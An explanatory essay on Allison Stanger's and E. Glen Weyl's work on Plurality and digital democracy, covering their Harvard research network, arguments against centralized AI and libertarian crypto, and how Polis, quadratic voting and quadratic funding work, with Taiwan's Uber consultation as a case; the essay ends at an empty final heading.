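# Allison Stanger and E. Glen Weyl on Plurality and Digital Democracy

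## What Stanger and Weyl have done together

Allison Stanger, a political scientist, and E. Glen Weyl, an economist, both write about how digital technology is affecting democracy. Both worry that a few companies have gained power over public life that voters never gave them. They have belonged to the same Harvard research network, shared a conference stage and written with several of the same co-authors, but they do not appear to have written an article or book together.

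Stanger is a professor at Middlebury College in Vermont. Her earlier books were about government. *One Nation Under Contract* (2009) dealt with the outsourcing of American foreign policy, and *Whistleblowers* (2019) with honesty in American public life. Since then she has turned to technology companies. According to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Congress has called her to testify six times, and in April 2024 she told a House committee that it should repeal Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. In *Who Elected Big Tech?*, a book for Yale University Press, she argues that these companies now govern public life in effect, with no legal responsibility for what they choose to show billions of people.

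Weyl taught economics at Chicago, Princeton and Yale before he moved to Microsoft. He once led the company's technical strategy on Web3, the attempt to rebuild online services on blockchains, and now runs Microsoft Research's Plural Technology Collaboratory. Outside the company, he founded the RadicalxChange Foundation and the Plurality Institute. He is an unusual critic of centralized AI (AI that a few companies or states build and control) because his employer is one of those companies.

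Audrey Tang, Weyl's main collaborator, came to politics through free software. The Wilson Center's *Conversation With Audrey Tang* credits Tang with reviving work on the programming languages Haskell and Perl, and with playing a large part in shaping g0v ("gov-zero"), a Taiwanese movement of volunteers who build civic technology. When Sunflower Movement activists occupied Taiwan's legislature for three weeks in 2014, Tang helped broadcast their demands and settle conflicts. Tang later became Taiwan's first digital minister.

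### Plurality and where it came from

Plurality is the name of Weyl and Tang's programme and of their 2024 book. In the book, they describe technology that "recognizes and harnesses the power of collaboration across social differences". That is, they want software and institutions that help people who disagree get something done together. They place this between techno-libertarianism, which would leave as much as possible to private contract, and centralized control of AI, both of which they reject. The name is partly a pun, because the Mandarin word 數位 can mean both "digital" and "plural". It is also a jab at the "Singularity", the imagined point at which AI makes human contributions obsolete.

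The programme grew out of a rather different book, *Radical Markets*, which Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner published in 2018. American Affairs' *E. Glen Weyl* gives its subtitle as *Uprooting Capitalism and Democracy for a Just Society*. Also in 2018, Weyl founded RadicalxChange to develop and test such ideas.

By February 2022, Weyl was calling himself a pluralist. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) wrote that he increasingly used "Plurality" for the direction he wanted technology to take. He said he had learned most since *Radical Markets* from three fellow members of the RadicalxChange board: Tang, Christopher Kulendran Thomas and Danielle Allen. Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, developed power-sharing liberalism, which holds that free and equal citizens must share in power as well as hold rights. She may be one reason Weyl and Stanger sometimes sound alike.

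Weyl and Tang wrote the 2024 book openly on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code, and they list "the Plurality Community" as a third author. The text is in the public domain, and volunteers have translated it into more than a dozen languages. RadicalxChange says in *Participatory governance for the age of AI* that the book inspired Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to help citizens understand and shape policy and that won eleven parliamentary seats in 2026. This is the movement's own account of its influence, and "inspired" could mean a large or small influence.

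### The Harvard network

GETTING-Plurality is a research network on governing emerging technology. "GETTING" stands for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance". Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launched the network with an undated notice, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, which names Allen as leader and lists Stanger and Weyl among the advisers, fellows and researchers. Weyl's LinkedIn profile lists him as a part-time senior adviser from March 2023, and the network's founding paper came out that month, so early 2023 is a reasonable guess for the launch date.

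Both already knew the Safra Center. Stanger was a senior fellow there in 2019–20, and Weyl co-chaired its task force on COVID-19. It is unclear whether they met there.

The network's aim is to work out how to guide and govern technology so that it supports democracy, collective intelligence (the ability of a group to know or decide things that its members could not alone) and other public goods. At the start it had four areas of work:

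- the ethics and governance of generative AI models
- shared ownership and governance with digital tools
- strategies for government agencies and global regulators
- new forms of public deliberation

The thinking behind this comes largely from the network's founding paper, which Weyl helped to write. Stanger, who joined the project later, did not sign it. In *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023) argue that blockchains and related tools have brought society to a "constitutional moment". They take the phrase from the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman and broaden it to mean a time when political institutions, civil society, the economy, the state or people's shared understanding of these things change so deeply that the rules of common life need rethinking, even if nobody amends the written constitution. The launch notice extends the claim to AI, and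 several of its sentences match the paper's almost word for word. The Ash Center's *Putting Flourishing First* calls the paper the network's "foundational white paper".

The network had nine outside partners at its launch, and Stanger or Weyl has ties to five of them. Weyl founded the Plurality Institute and RadicalxChange and works for Microsoft Research. Stanger was a founding member of the Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna and has advised a humanities programme within the Open Society University Network. Microsoft has also funded the network, as have the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and the accounting firm EY. Readers of the network's work on corporate power should know about this funding, though it doesn't discredit that work.

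The network now sits in Allen's lab at the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, part of the Harvard Kennedy School. Stanger has had a larger formal role than Weyl. The Ash Center's *Allison Stanger* page lists her as co-director from February 2024 to January 2026, though a paper from January 2024 already gives her that title. Weyl is a senior adviser and one of 28 ordinary members on the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page. The other members include the philosopher Seth Lazar, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the head of governance research at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. People with such different jobs and interests are unlikely to agree on everything, so membership is weak evidence of what any one of them believes.

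The network has also advised the US government. In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2023) asked the public for comments to help it write a national AI strategy. The network responded with three memos, which the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The first was about using AI to strengthen democracy while protecting democratic institutions from it. The second, on national security, sorted AI systems into tiers of hazard and suggested how regulators might organise themselves. The third, written with the think tank New America, made recommendations on growth and good jobs. The Ash Center credits all three to the network rather than to individuals, so they are poor evidence that Stanger and Weyl worked together.

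Later submissions did name people. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) sent the White House comments on its planned AI Action Plan and credited them to Sarah Hubbard, Shlomit Wagman, Stanger and unnamed "others". The GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) also named Stanger among the contributors to its advice to the National Science Foundation on a research strategy for AI.

### A panel and a workshop

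The clearest record of the two appearing together is from May 8, 2024, when the network held a conference on the political economy of AI. Speakers spent most of the day on problems. The Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI* reports that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler spoke about how the industry's data collection favours monopolies and widens the gap in power between managers and workers, and that Sharon Block spoke about the poorly regulated labour of the people who label data for AI models. Stanger moderated the last panel, which was meant to imagine alternatives. The speakers were Weyl, Nathan Sanders of the Berkman Klein Center and the economist Rebecca Henderson of Harvard Business School.

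They gave three different answers. Henderson wanted people to rediscover the pleasures of nature and of each other's company away from screens. Sanders presented his work with Schneier on public AI, meaning AI that serves the public interest and acts as a counterweight to the big companies. Weyl discussed the book he wrote with Tang and the digital movement in Taiwan, and argued for technology that supports democratic deliberation. The Ash Center's brief summary records none of Stanger's remarks, so it doesn't show whether Weyl persuaded her. The event also led to no joint work by the two. Pascal introduced five essays by participants in *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*, and neither Stanger nor Weyl wrote one.

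Weyl also brought the *Plurality* book to the network's research workshop, a series of 75-minute online sessions for which everyone is expected to read the text beforehand. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* announcement describes the book as an open, collaborative project and lists three of its chapters for discussion. The commentator was Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computational scientist who helped create the MIT Media Lab. Stanger isn't listed for that session, but the same series discussed a paper she had co-written. Allen presented it, and the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich commented.

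### Who signed what

At least four people have written with both Stanger and Weyl: Allen, Tang, Woojin Lim (a Harvard student in Allen's lab) and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality who, like Weyl, has worked at Microsoft. Lanier's list of his own writings has three articles with Weyl, one with Stanger, and "Sunset and Renew", a paper on reforming Section 230 that he wrote with Stanger and Tang. Tang wrote *Plurality* with Weyl, as well as a later paper about prosocial media, a design for platforms that show which communities a post unites or divides. Microsoft Research lists that paper with Weyl's other recent work, including *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026).

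| Authors | Work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stanger, Allen and four others | *A Roadmap for Governing AI* | January 2024 |
| Stanger and Lanier | "The One Internet Hack That Could Save Everything" (*Wired*) | February 2024 |
| Stanger, Lanier and Tang | "Sunset and Renew" (Ash Center) | October 2024 |
| Weyl, Allen and five others | "How AI Fails Us" | December 2021 |
| Weyl, Allen and four others | *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* | March 2023 |
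| Weyl and Allen | "The Real Dangers of Generative AI" (*Journal of Democracy*) | January 2024 |
| Weyl and Lanier | "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society" (*Harvard Business Review*) | September 2018 |
| Weyl and Lanier | "How Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic" (*Foreign Affairs*) | March 2020 |
| Weyl and Lanier | "The Invasion of Ukraine Dramatizes the Folly of 'The Sovereign Individual'" (*The Information*) | February 2022 |
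| Weyl, Tang and the Plurality Community | *Plurality* | 2024 |
| Weyl, Tang and four others | Paper on prosocial media | January 2026 |

Weyl's work with Allen and Lanier goes back further than Stanger's. He published with Lanier in 2018 and with Allen in 2021. The earliest of Stanger's pieces in the table came out in the first weeks of 2024, about when she became co-director. In January 2024, Allen published one paper with Weyl and another with Stanger.

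The two circles have also praised each other's books. Allen's endorsement is one of three on the *Plurality* website, next to those of Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Tang, in turn, endorsed Stanger's book for readers who believe "that code should serve the law, not override it". Blurbs carry little weight, especially from a co-author, but this one states a principle that would annoy many people in crypto.

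*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), which Stanger co-wrote, is the nearest thing to a text she shares with Weyl. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues state that they adapted or reprinted material, with permission, from several of the network's earlier papers, including the 2023 paper on decentralized technologies, which Weyl co-wrote, and the memos to the White House. The roadmap therefore reuses some of Weyl's joint work, but it doesn't mark which passages came from which source.

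One argument appears in both papers. The 2023 paper recalls that the American founders expected distance to moderate politics. People with extreme views would live far apart, and to be heard they would have to go through elected representatives, who would mediate between them and soften their demands. Social media lets the same people find each other and organise directly, which removes part of the representatives' role. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* makes the point in two sentences and warns that institutions built on an eighteenth-century idea of geography may become unstable. The argument is good and bears on Stanger's work on platforms as much as on Weyl's. But neither of them needs to have got it from the other, because Allen and Lim signed both papers.

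## The case against centralized AI and libertarian crypto

In *A Widening Gulf*, an early chapter of *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang borrow three ideologies from the computer game *Civilization VI*. They oppose the first two, which they call Technocracy and Libertarianism, and support the third, Digital Democracy.

Technocracy is the vision behind centralized AI. In this vision, machines make goods so cheap that scarcity mostly ends, but a small group probably controls the machines, so the state pays everyone a basic income. Because AI might also escape human control, a few trusted people decide who may use it. Weyl and Tang associate this vision with Sam Altman of OpenAI and China's official AI plan. Libertarianism is the vision behind much of crypto. Libertarians imagine that cryptography and private money will let individuals trade without governments, and that politics will gradually disappear.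 Weyl and Tang name the investor Peter Thiel as the central thinker of this vision.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarianism. Weyl and Tang say that AI threatens democracy by pushing societies toward authoritarianism, because it helps a few people watch and steer everyone else. They say crypto and social media also threaten democracy, but by weakening shared rules and social ties, which pushes societies toward social collapse.

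They also think both visions rest on a mistaken idea of people. Vitalik Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, traces this part of the book to the sociologist Georg Simmel. Simmel thought that city dwellers become individuals by belonging to many groups at once. They work with one, worship with another and support a sports team with a third, and hardly anyone else has the same mix. A planner who wants one best answer for the whole population overlooks these groups, as does a libertarian who sees people only as customers, each free to leave.

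Weyl and Tang acknowledge that they accept some widespread criticisms of technology "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence". One of their footnotes on polarization cites a study that, according to its title, found that greater internet use is not associated with faster polarization among American demographic groups. In another footnote, they concede that disruptive technology can help democracy where the state is weak, as when young Nigerians used social media and cryptocurrency in the #EndSARS protests of 2020. The chapter is more useful as a description of people's fears than as proof that technology caused the harm.

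### Is autonomous AI unproductive?

Weyl had argued against Technocracy before the book. In *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), Weyl, Allen and five colleagues criticised what they called "actually existing AI". They adapted the phrase from "actually existing socialism" to judge the field by what its richest laboratories were doing. OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory all measured progress against human ability and wanted machines that could work without people. Siddarth and colleagues thought the underlying methods were useful for helping people, but they objected to the goal and called the results "unproductive and dangerous".

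The economic half of this charge rests on work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguished between displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In the United States the two roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Then displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed and workers' share fell. Productivity growth had also halved since the mid-1970s. Siddarth and colleagues list several causes, including market power and weaker regulation, but put the turn towards automation first.

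This is decent evidence that automation can hurt workers, but weak evidence about autonomous AI, because the figures stop in 2017, before chatbots were in serious commercial use. The book's version of the argument also doesn't explain why growth was so poor when the technologies it admires did so well. Weyl and Tang blame slow growth partly on Technocracy, yet they say that the great inventions of the period (the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone) owed little to it. They could answer that firms were automating factories and offices at the same time. That is plausible, but it would mean that ordinary automation slowed growth, rather than the ambition to build a thinking machine.

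AI systems have also become much better since 2021. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write much of the code at the companies that build them. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that the pursuit of autonomy can produce something very useful.

The critics have a better case when they question whether these abilities make the whole economy more productive. According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu says that automation is worthwhile only when machines do a task much better or more cheaply than people, and when the cost of integrating them doesn't outweigh the gain. He would prefer AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before. But he also accepts that automation could bring big gains, so his claim is milder and easier to defend than the one he signed in 2021.

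Weyl was still making the stronger claim in November 2025, in a talk at the Berkman Klein Center. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that separating digital systems from people makes them dangerous, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable, and "not useful", because they stand outside production and human participation. He also said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things no single person can. His example was kaizen, the Japanese system that gives factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so they can improve their own step.

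The comparison works up to a point, since a carmaker can build a car and none of its workers could do so alone. But the fact that groups outdo individuals doesn't show that machines can't outdo groups. A corporation also consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the press, and Stanger wrote a book about those who do. A company staffed by machines would lose that check, however productive it was, and that ought to worry Weyl.

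By July 2026 Weyl had shifted his emphasis to who gains from AI. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing much faster than the institutions around it. The first danger they name is "productivity without prosperity", a concern that assumes AI is useful. They argue that new technologies pay off broadly only after heavy spending on skills and reorganisation. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and much more from rearranging the work around small motors.

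They call the remedy "reverse alignment". AI alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue goals compatible with human values. Reverse alignment means preparing laws, workplaces, schools and public bodies for AI, and the essay covers twelve such areas. The second danger they describe, "execution without verification", comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Once text and code cost almost nothing to make, human time to check them becomes scarce. Catalini and his co-authors seem to have worked this way. They thank four chatbots for "scalable execution" and say the humans provided "intent and verification".

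Weyl and colleagues say this social preparation gets a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), the notice for a discussion of the essay, compares it instead with the billions spent on alignment. The imbalance is plausible, but both comparisons are rhetorical rather than measured.

### Does it concentrate power?

The argument about power has held up better, though it began with a weak comparison. Siddarth and colleagues noted that in a single year Microsoft had put $1 billion, through OpenAI, into GPT-3, a language model developed by about 150 people, or nearly $7 million per employee. They calculated that Soviet investment in 1975 came to roughly the same amount per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency. The comparison is weak because Gosplan planned investment for a whole country, while OpenAI was building one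 product.

They also thought that the pursuit of autonomy caused the concentration. If engineers want credit for a machine that works alone, they will put more money into the machine and involve fewer people. This may explain some of it, but the cost of computing probably explains more. A model that helps writers costs as much to train as one of the same size that replaces them, so a laboratory with Plurality's goals would still have to raise the money.

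In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, Allen and Weyl (2024) treat concentrated power as one of two connected threats. They call it "singularity", the word that Plurality's name mocks. In their view, it matters little whether the single will in charge belongs to engineers, a corporation, a dictator or a machine, because none of these leaves room for self-government. They compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which had a similar budget but more than a thousand times as many workers. The Manhattan Project also had one limited task, and the government shut it down afterwards, whereas OpenAI wants to sell its technology to most of the economy.

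The other threat is "collapse", the failure of things democracies take for granted. A state can't run a fair election unless it knows who its citizens are, but generative AI makes documents, faces and voices easy to copy, and secrets easy to work out. Allen and Weyl point out that Sherlock Holmes could easily guess the name of your primary school, and ask what happens when every fraudster has a Holmes. The US Social Security number was already a weak spot. Its designers meant it only for running Social Security, but it became the usual proof of identity, and Americans give it out so often that they can't keep it secret.

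Collapse can also be social, because citizens need some common facts to act together. In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, the lower classes get entertaining digital content that makes collective action impossible, while the elite all read the same printed newspaper and can coordinate. Allen and Weyl fear that AI will give everyone the kind of media that the lower classes get in the novel.

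The simplest solution to each of the two threats makes the other worse. If governments slow AI down or limit it to a few developers, they reduce fraud but concentrate power, while encouraging everyone to publish open models spreads both power and fraud. Dictatorships have an easier time because they only have to avoid chaos.

Allen and Weyl consider three responses. "Retreat" means relying less on digital contact and more on meeting in person. "Containment" means detecting and labelling what AI produces, for example with watermarks. They prefer "mobilization", in which democracies use AI and modern cryptography to strengthen themselves. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets people prove their age without revealing anything else. This plan is attractive if governments can move fast enough. Discouragingly, Allen and Weyl recall that Altman tried and failed to get public backing for OpenAI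 before he turned to private investors.

An event in June 2026 supports the argument about power better than any ratio of money to staff. As Weyl and colleagues recount, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Weyl and his co-authors use the episode to show how far institutions lag behind the technology. Whether or not the order was wise, one instruction to one company was enough to end everyone's access. That fits Allen and Weyl's warning two years earlier that AI development was creating "choke points" that a government could seize.

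The third danger in the 2026 essay, "capacity without constraint", is less visible. Some limits on state power are practical rather than constitutional. Investigating people takes effort, so officials can't pursue everyone they dislike. AI removes much of that effort, and the executive branch gains most because it already runs the agencies. Weyl and his co-authors want permanent records of AI-assisted government decisions, and public legal models that would help ordinary people challenge those decisions.

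### What Stanger signed

Stanger starts from a similar worry about power but has jointly proposed different remedies. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, she, Allen and their co-authors reject governance that is merely "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending". They want governments to ask first what would help people flourish, and their answer is political stability and economic empowerment.

The theory behind this is Allen's power-sharing liberalism. Liberals have often cared most about negative liberties, such as freedom from interference. Allen and colleagues want to restore protection for positive liberties, such as the right to take part in governing. On this view, a company could treat its users kindly and respect their privacy but still wrong them by giving them no say. Under this theory, governments should therefore do more than punish harm. The roadmap calls for large investments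 in public goods, personnel and democracy, and ends with ways to carry them out.

The GETTING-Plurality Research Network was more specific in its 2025 advice to the White House, to which Stanger contributed. Its first recommendation was public AI infrastructure, meaning that the government would own some of what AI needs, such as computing power. This would make the government less dependent on a few companies and fund work that the market neglects. The network presented it as a way to supplement private AI, not replace it.

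It also asked the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked with companies and academics on technical standards. It suggested an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against dirty money. The AI version would set minimum safety standards, send in independent auditors and require regular reports. Countries have a practical reason to follow the financial rules because their banks need to deal with foreign banks. AI developers depend less on one another, so an AI task force would need another way to enforce its rules, perhaps through access to advanced chips.

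The network also wanted government agencies to buy AI from several suppliers and to keep confidential or personal data out of commercial models unless a contract protects it, for instance by forbidding the company to train on it. Stanger warned separately in 2025 about AI companies and government data. Her concern follows from her work on outsourcing, because a contractor that learns from the state's records may come to know more about citizens than their representatives do.

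These proposals differ from Weyl's in tone and partly in substance. The network justified public AI on grounds of national security and competition with China. In his November talk, Weyl dismissed the question of whether East or West would win, saying that if two drivers are racing towards a wall, the winner is the one who swerves. Some of the difference may be tactical, since the network was writing for an administration that cared about winning. But Weyl's later essay highlights a problem with public AI. If AI already strengthens the executive too much, giving the executive its own computers could make things worse unless courts and legislatures can control how it uses them.

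### Why trust can't be for sale

Weyl and his co-authors, not Stanger, make the argument about crypto. They repeat the familiar complaint that digital currencies have encouraged speculation, fraud and tax evasion, but their more interesting argument is about what a market can record.

In "Decentralized Society" (2022), Weyl, Buterin and Puja Ohlhaver argued that most crypto tokens work as money but not as a record of reputation, because their owners can sell them. If a university issued degrees as ordinary tokens, a graduate could sell hers, and the token would show only that somebody had paid for it. They therefore proposed "soulbound" tokens, which the holder can't transfer. Universities, employers and clubs would issue the tokens to a person's account, where together they would work like a CV that other people had written. A lender could then judge borrowers by their record instead of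 demanding collateral.

One serious objection is privacy, since a public list of someone's memberships could reveal their religion, politics and friends. Cryptography can hide entries from strangers, but an employer or landlord can still insist on seeing them. The other is coercion. A token you can't sell may also be hard to get rid of, and a church or former employer that issued it keeps some power over you.

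In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang apply the same idea to identity. Buterin quotes their criticism of systems that rely on fingerprints or eye scans. A government that checks biometrics at every step, as with India's Aadhaar, can track people everywhere, while a company that uses them only to open an account, as Worldcoin does, can't stop people from selling the account. Weyl and Tang would have friends, schools and doctors vouch for different facts about a person. For example, three out of five chosen friends or institutions might help someone recover a lost key. Buterin thinks this works well for account recovery, where a bad choice of friends mostly hurts the person who made it. Voting and basic income are harder because the whole community has to agree on who belongs.

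Weyl and Tang also like local currencies that holders can't exchange for ordinary money without the community's consent. They don't want to abolish markets, which they think are a safer way for people who share little to cooperate than a world government would be. Weyl isn't against blockchains either, as his part in the network's 2023 paper shows.

### Buterin's doubts

Buterin is a friendly critic. He invented a funding method with Weyl and contributed an example to the book. He also agrees that the crypto community has outgrown the wish to escape politics. Blockchains last for years and depend on shared research and free software, so their users need some form of governance.

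Weyl uses phone scams to explain how his view differs from libertarianism. Google planned an Android feature that would analyse calls on the phone itself and warn the user of fraud. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, saw it as a step towards something more oppressive. Weyl prefers Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that lets people turn each filter on or off, so unhappy users can drop one without leaving the whole system.

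But Buterin doubts that Plurality is a single theory. He notes that one can believe voting rules should take account of social ties and still think that great works come from one author. The principles can also support opposite conclusions. A billionaire might add useful variety to a world of similar governments, or a more active government might add it to a world of similar billionaires, and readers will probably choose whichever they already preferred. He adds that Weyl and Tang say much about combining different views but little about telling good ideas from bad. This gap matters in a programme meant to replace rule by experts, because some questions have wrong answers.

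Buterin also finds their hopes modest. They think Plurality could raise economic output in the workplace by 10 percent and lengthen life by two decades, while he wants a future thousands of times better than the present. He sees that this is a problem for anyone who values diversity. Small leads stay small when technology improves steadily, but if each advance speeds up the next, the leader pulls away and may overtake everyone else combined. Buterin thinks Plurality can prevent this through public funding and through property rights that give the makers of very powerful things only part ownership. He doesn't say who would impose those rules before the leader became strong enough to ignore them.

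## How Plurality's collective-intelligence tools work

If neither experts nor markets should run everything, groups need ways to find out what they agree on and to choose between options when they can't have them all. Weyl and Tang recommend finding agreement with Polis, a free program that maps opinions, and making choices with quadratic voting and funding, which Weyl helped to develop.

### Polis

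A Polis conversation starts with a question from an organiser, such as how a government should regulate Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's. Tang says in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that trolls have much less reason to troll when they can't reply.

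The software then looks for people who vote alike, using the steps Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It also drops people who cast fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements in a few, turns the table into a flat map on which people with similar votes sit close together. Finally, the software tries dividing the people on the map into two to five groups and keeps the number that separates them best.

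To find common ground, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement. It adds one to the group's agree votes, adds two to its total votes and divides the first number by the second. Then it multiplies the results for all the groups, so a low figure in any group drags down the whole score. Suppose that 80 people oppose Uber, 20 support it and everyone votes on two statements:

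| Statement | Agree, of 80 opponents | Agree, of 20 supporters | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban Uber" | 76 | 2 | 78 | 0.13 |
| "Every driver must have insurance" | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0.47 |

The ban gets more votes, but its score is 77/82 × 3/22, or 0.13. Insurance scores 57/82 × 15/22, or 0.47, and comes first. This method, called bridging, ranks statements higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. Some social media platforms now apply the same idea to posts.

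However, the scores depend on the groups, which depend partly on how the software calculates them. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. The software always looks for at least two groups, so it tends to split even a public that mostly agrees. It also starts each update from its previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better, but an organiser who announces that the public has two camps may be reporting a division that the software produced.

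The software also favours statements that people agree with when it chooses which to show next. After ten votes each, a statement that every voter agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one that every voter disagreed with, other things being equal. A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, apparently with little complaint. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis isn't designed for votes of this kind, and that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

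Somebody also has to explain the results, which took dozens of hours of human work per conversation, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). Language models now do some of this work, with mixed success. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes an event on fraud where volunteers used AI to tidy up participants' wording. One opinion contained a Mandarin word that can mean either a driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang. The AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants.

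### Quadratic voting and funding

Polis gives a mild preference the same weight as a passionate one, while quadratic voting lets people show how much they care. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 10 votes on one issue, or 5 votes on each of four issues, since each set of 5 uses 25.

Squaring the number of votes to set their cost leads people to buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5, and a sensible voter stops when the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys about three times as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, she would put all her credits on her favourite issue. Lalley and Weyl, in *Quadratic voting*, argue that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional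 to how much people care. They assume that people value a vote in proportion to how much they want to change the outcome.

In *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (2023), Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, including Weyl, studied a version of quadratic voting in which voters pay real money for their votes and everyone else shares the payments. They proved that as the group grows, the chance of choosing the option with the greatest total benefit approaches certainty. The proof assumes that voters' preferences are independent and that a dollar matters as much to a poor voter as to a rich one, and it doesn't cover small groups or voters who collude. Eguia and colleagues therefore don't propose it as democracies' main way to settle ideological choices. Using credits instead of money avoids selling votes to the rich, and Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives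 have used credits to divide $40 million among competing proposals.

Quadratic funding, which Weyl designed with Buterin and the economist Zoë Hitzig, applies the idea to donations. A project's total funding is calculated by adding up the square roots of the gifts it receives and squaring the sum. A single $100 gift gives a project $100 (10²), while a hundred $1 gifts give it $10,000 (100²), of which a sponsor such as a city or foundation pays $9,900. If the sponsor doesn't have enough money, it can scale down all the subsidies. The aim is to help projects that benefit many people a little, since no one person has much reason to pay for them alone.

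The main weakness is that people can cheat. A donor who splits $100 among a hundred fake accounts turns it into $10,000. Real people can also cheat by coordinating. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different issues. Alone, each can buy 10 votes on her own issue. If both agree to spend 49 credits on each issue, each issue gets 14 votes, although neither voter cares any more than before.

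Identity checks can stop fake accounts, and secret ballots make it harder to buy votes because the seller can't prove how she voted. Neither stops friends from making a deal. Under the original formula, if a hundred donors give $1 each, each of their 4,950 pairs adds $2 to the subsidy, for a total of $9,900. Buterin proposed reducing what a pair adds when the same two people keep funding the same projects. In "Decentralized Society", he, Weyl and Ohlhaver suggested doing the same for people with shared memberships, which non-transferable tokens could record. If the discount were nine-tenths, a cheat with a hundred accounts would still get a subsidy of $990 on $100 in donations.

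A heavier discount would hurt honest groups, because members of a village or a church also tend to support the same things. In a panel discussion transcribed in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Ohlhaver called policing the line between cooperation and collusion "a very tricky question". No formula can settle it, because colluders and honest groups can give in the same pattern.

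### Taiwan and Uber

The most famous test of Polis came in 2015, when vTaiwan, a consultation project that g0v volunteers had built, used it to ask the public about Uber. The organisers invited Uber and taxi drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach others. Small and colleagues report nearly 2,000 participants, of whom 1,238 remained after the software dropped those who had cast too few votes. Shareable reports 3,000 participants.

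The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, with about twice as many opponents, but MIT Technology Review reports that nearly everyone came to accept seven statements, including that drivers should be free to join several fleets. Wording made a big difference. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Some of the agreement was also shallow, since almost anyone can support "a fair regulatory regime" without agreeing on the main dispute, which was whether Uber drivers need taxi licences.

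Tang took the statements into talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts. In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang says the consultation helped create a new category of taxi that could charge more when demand was high but never less than the meter. In December 2016, however, the legislature raised the fines for Uber's drivers to what the company called the largest in the world. Uber complained to Fortune (2016) that legislators had acted "without consultation", although it had taken part in the earlier talks.

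Uber then offered rides through car-rental firms. The Taipei Times (2019) reports that the transport ministry responded with an "Uber clause", which would make rental firms charge by the hour or day, and that some drivers joined the government's new taxi scheme to avoid penalties. Uber eventually agreed to work with licensed taxi fleets. This looks a lot like the outcome participants wanted, with Uber operating inside a better taxi system. But it took about four years and the threat of heavy fines, so Polis deserves credit for finding a direction but not for ending the dispute.

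### What happened next

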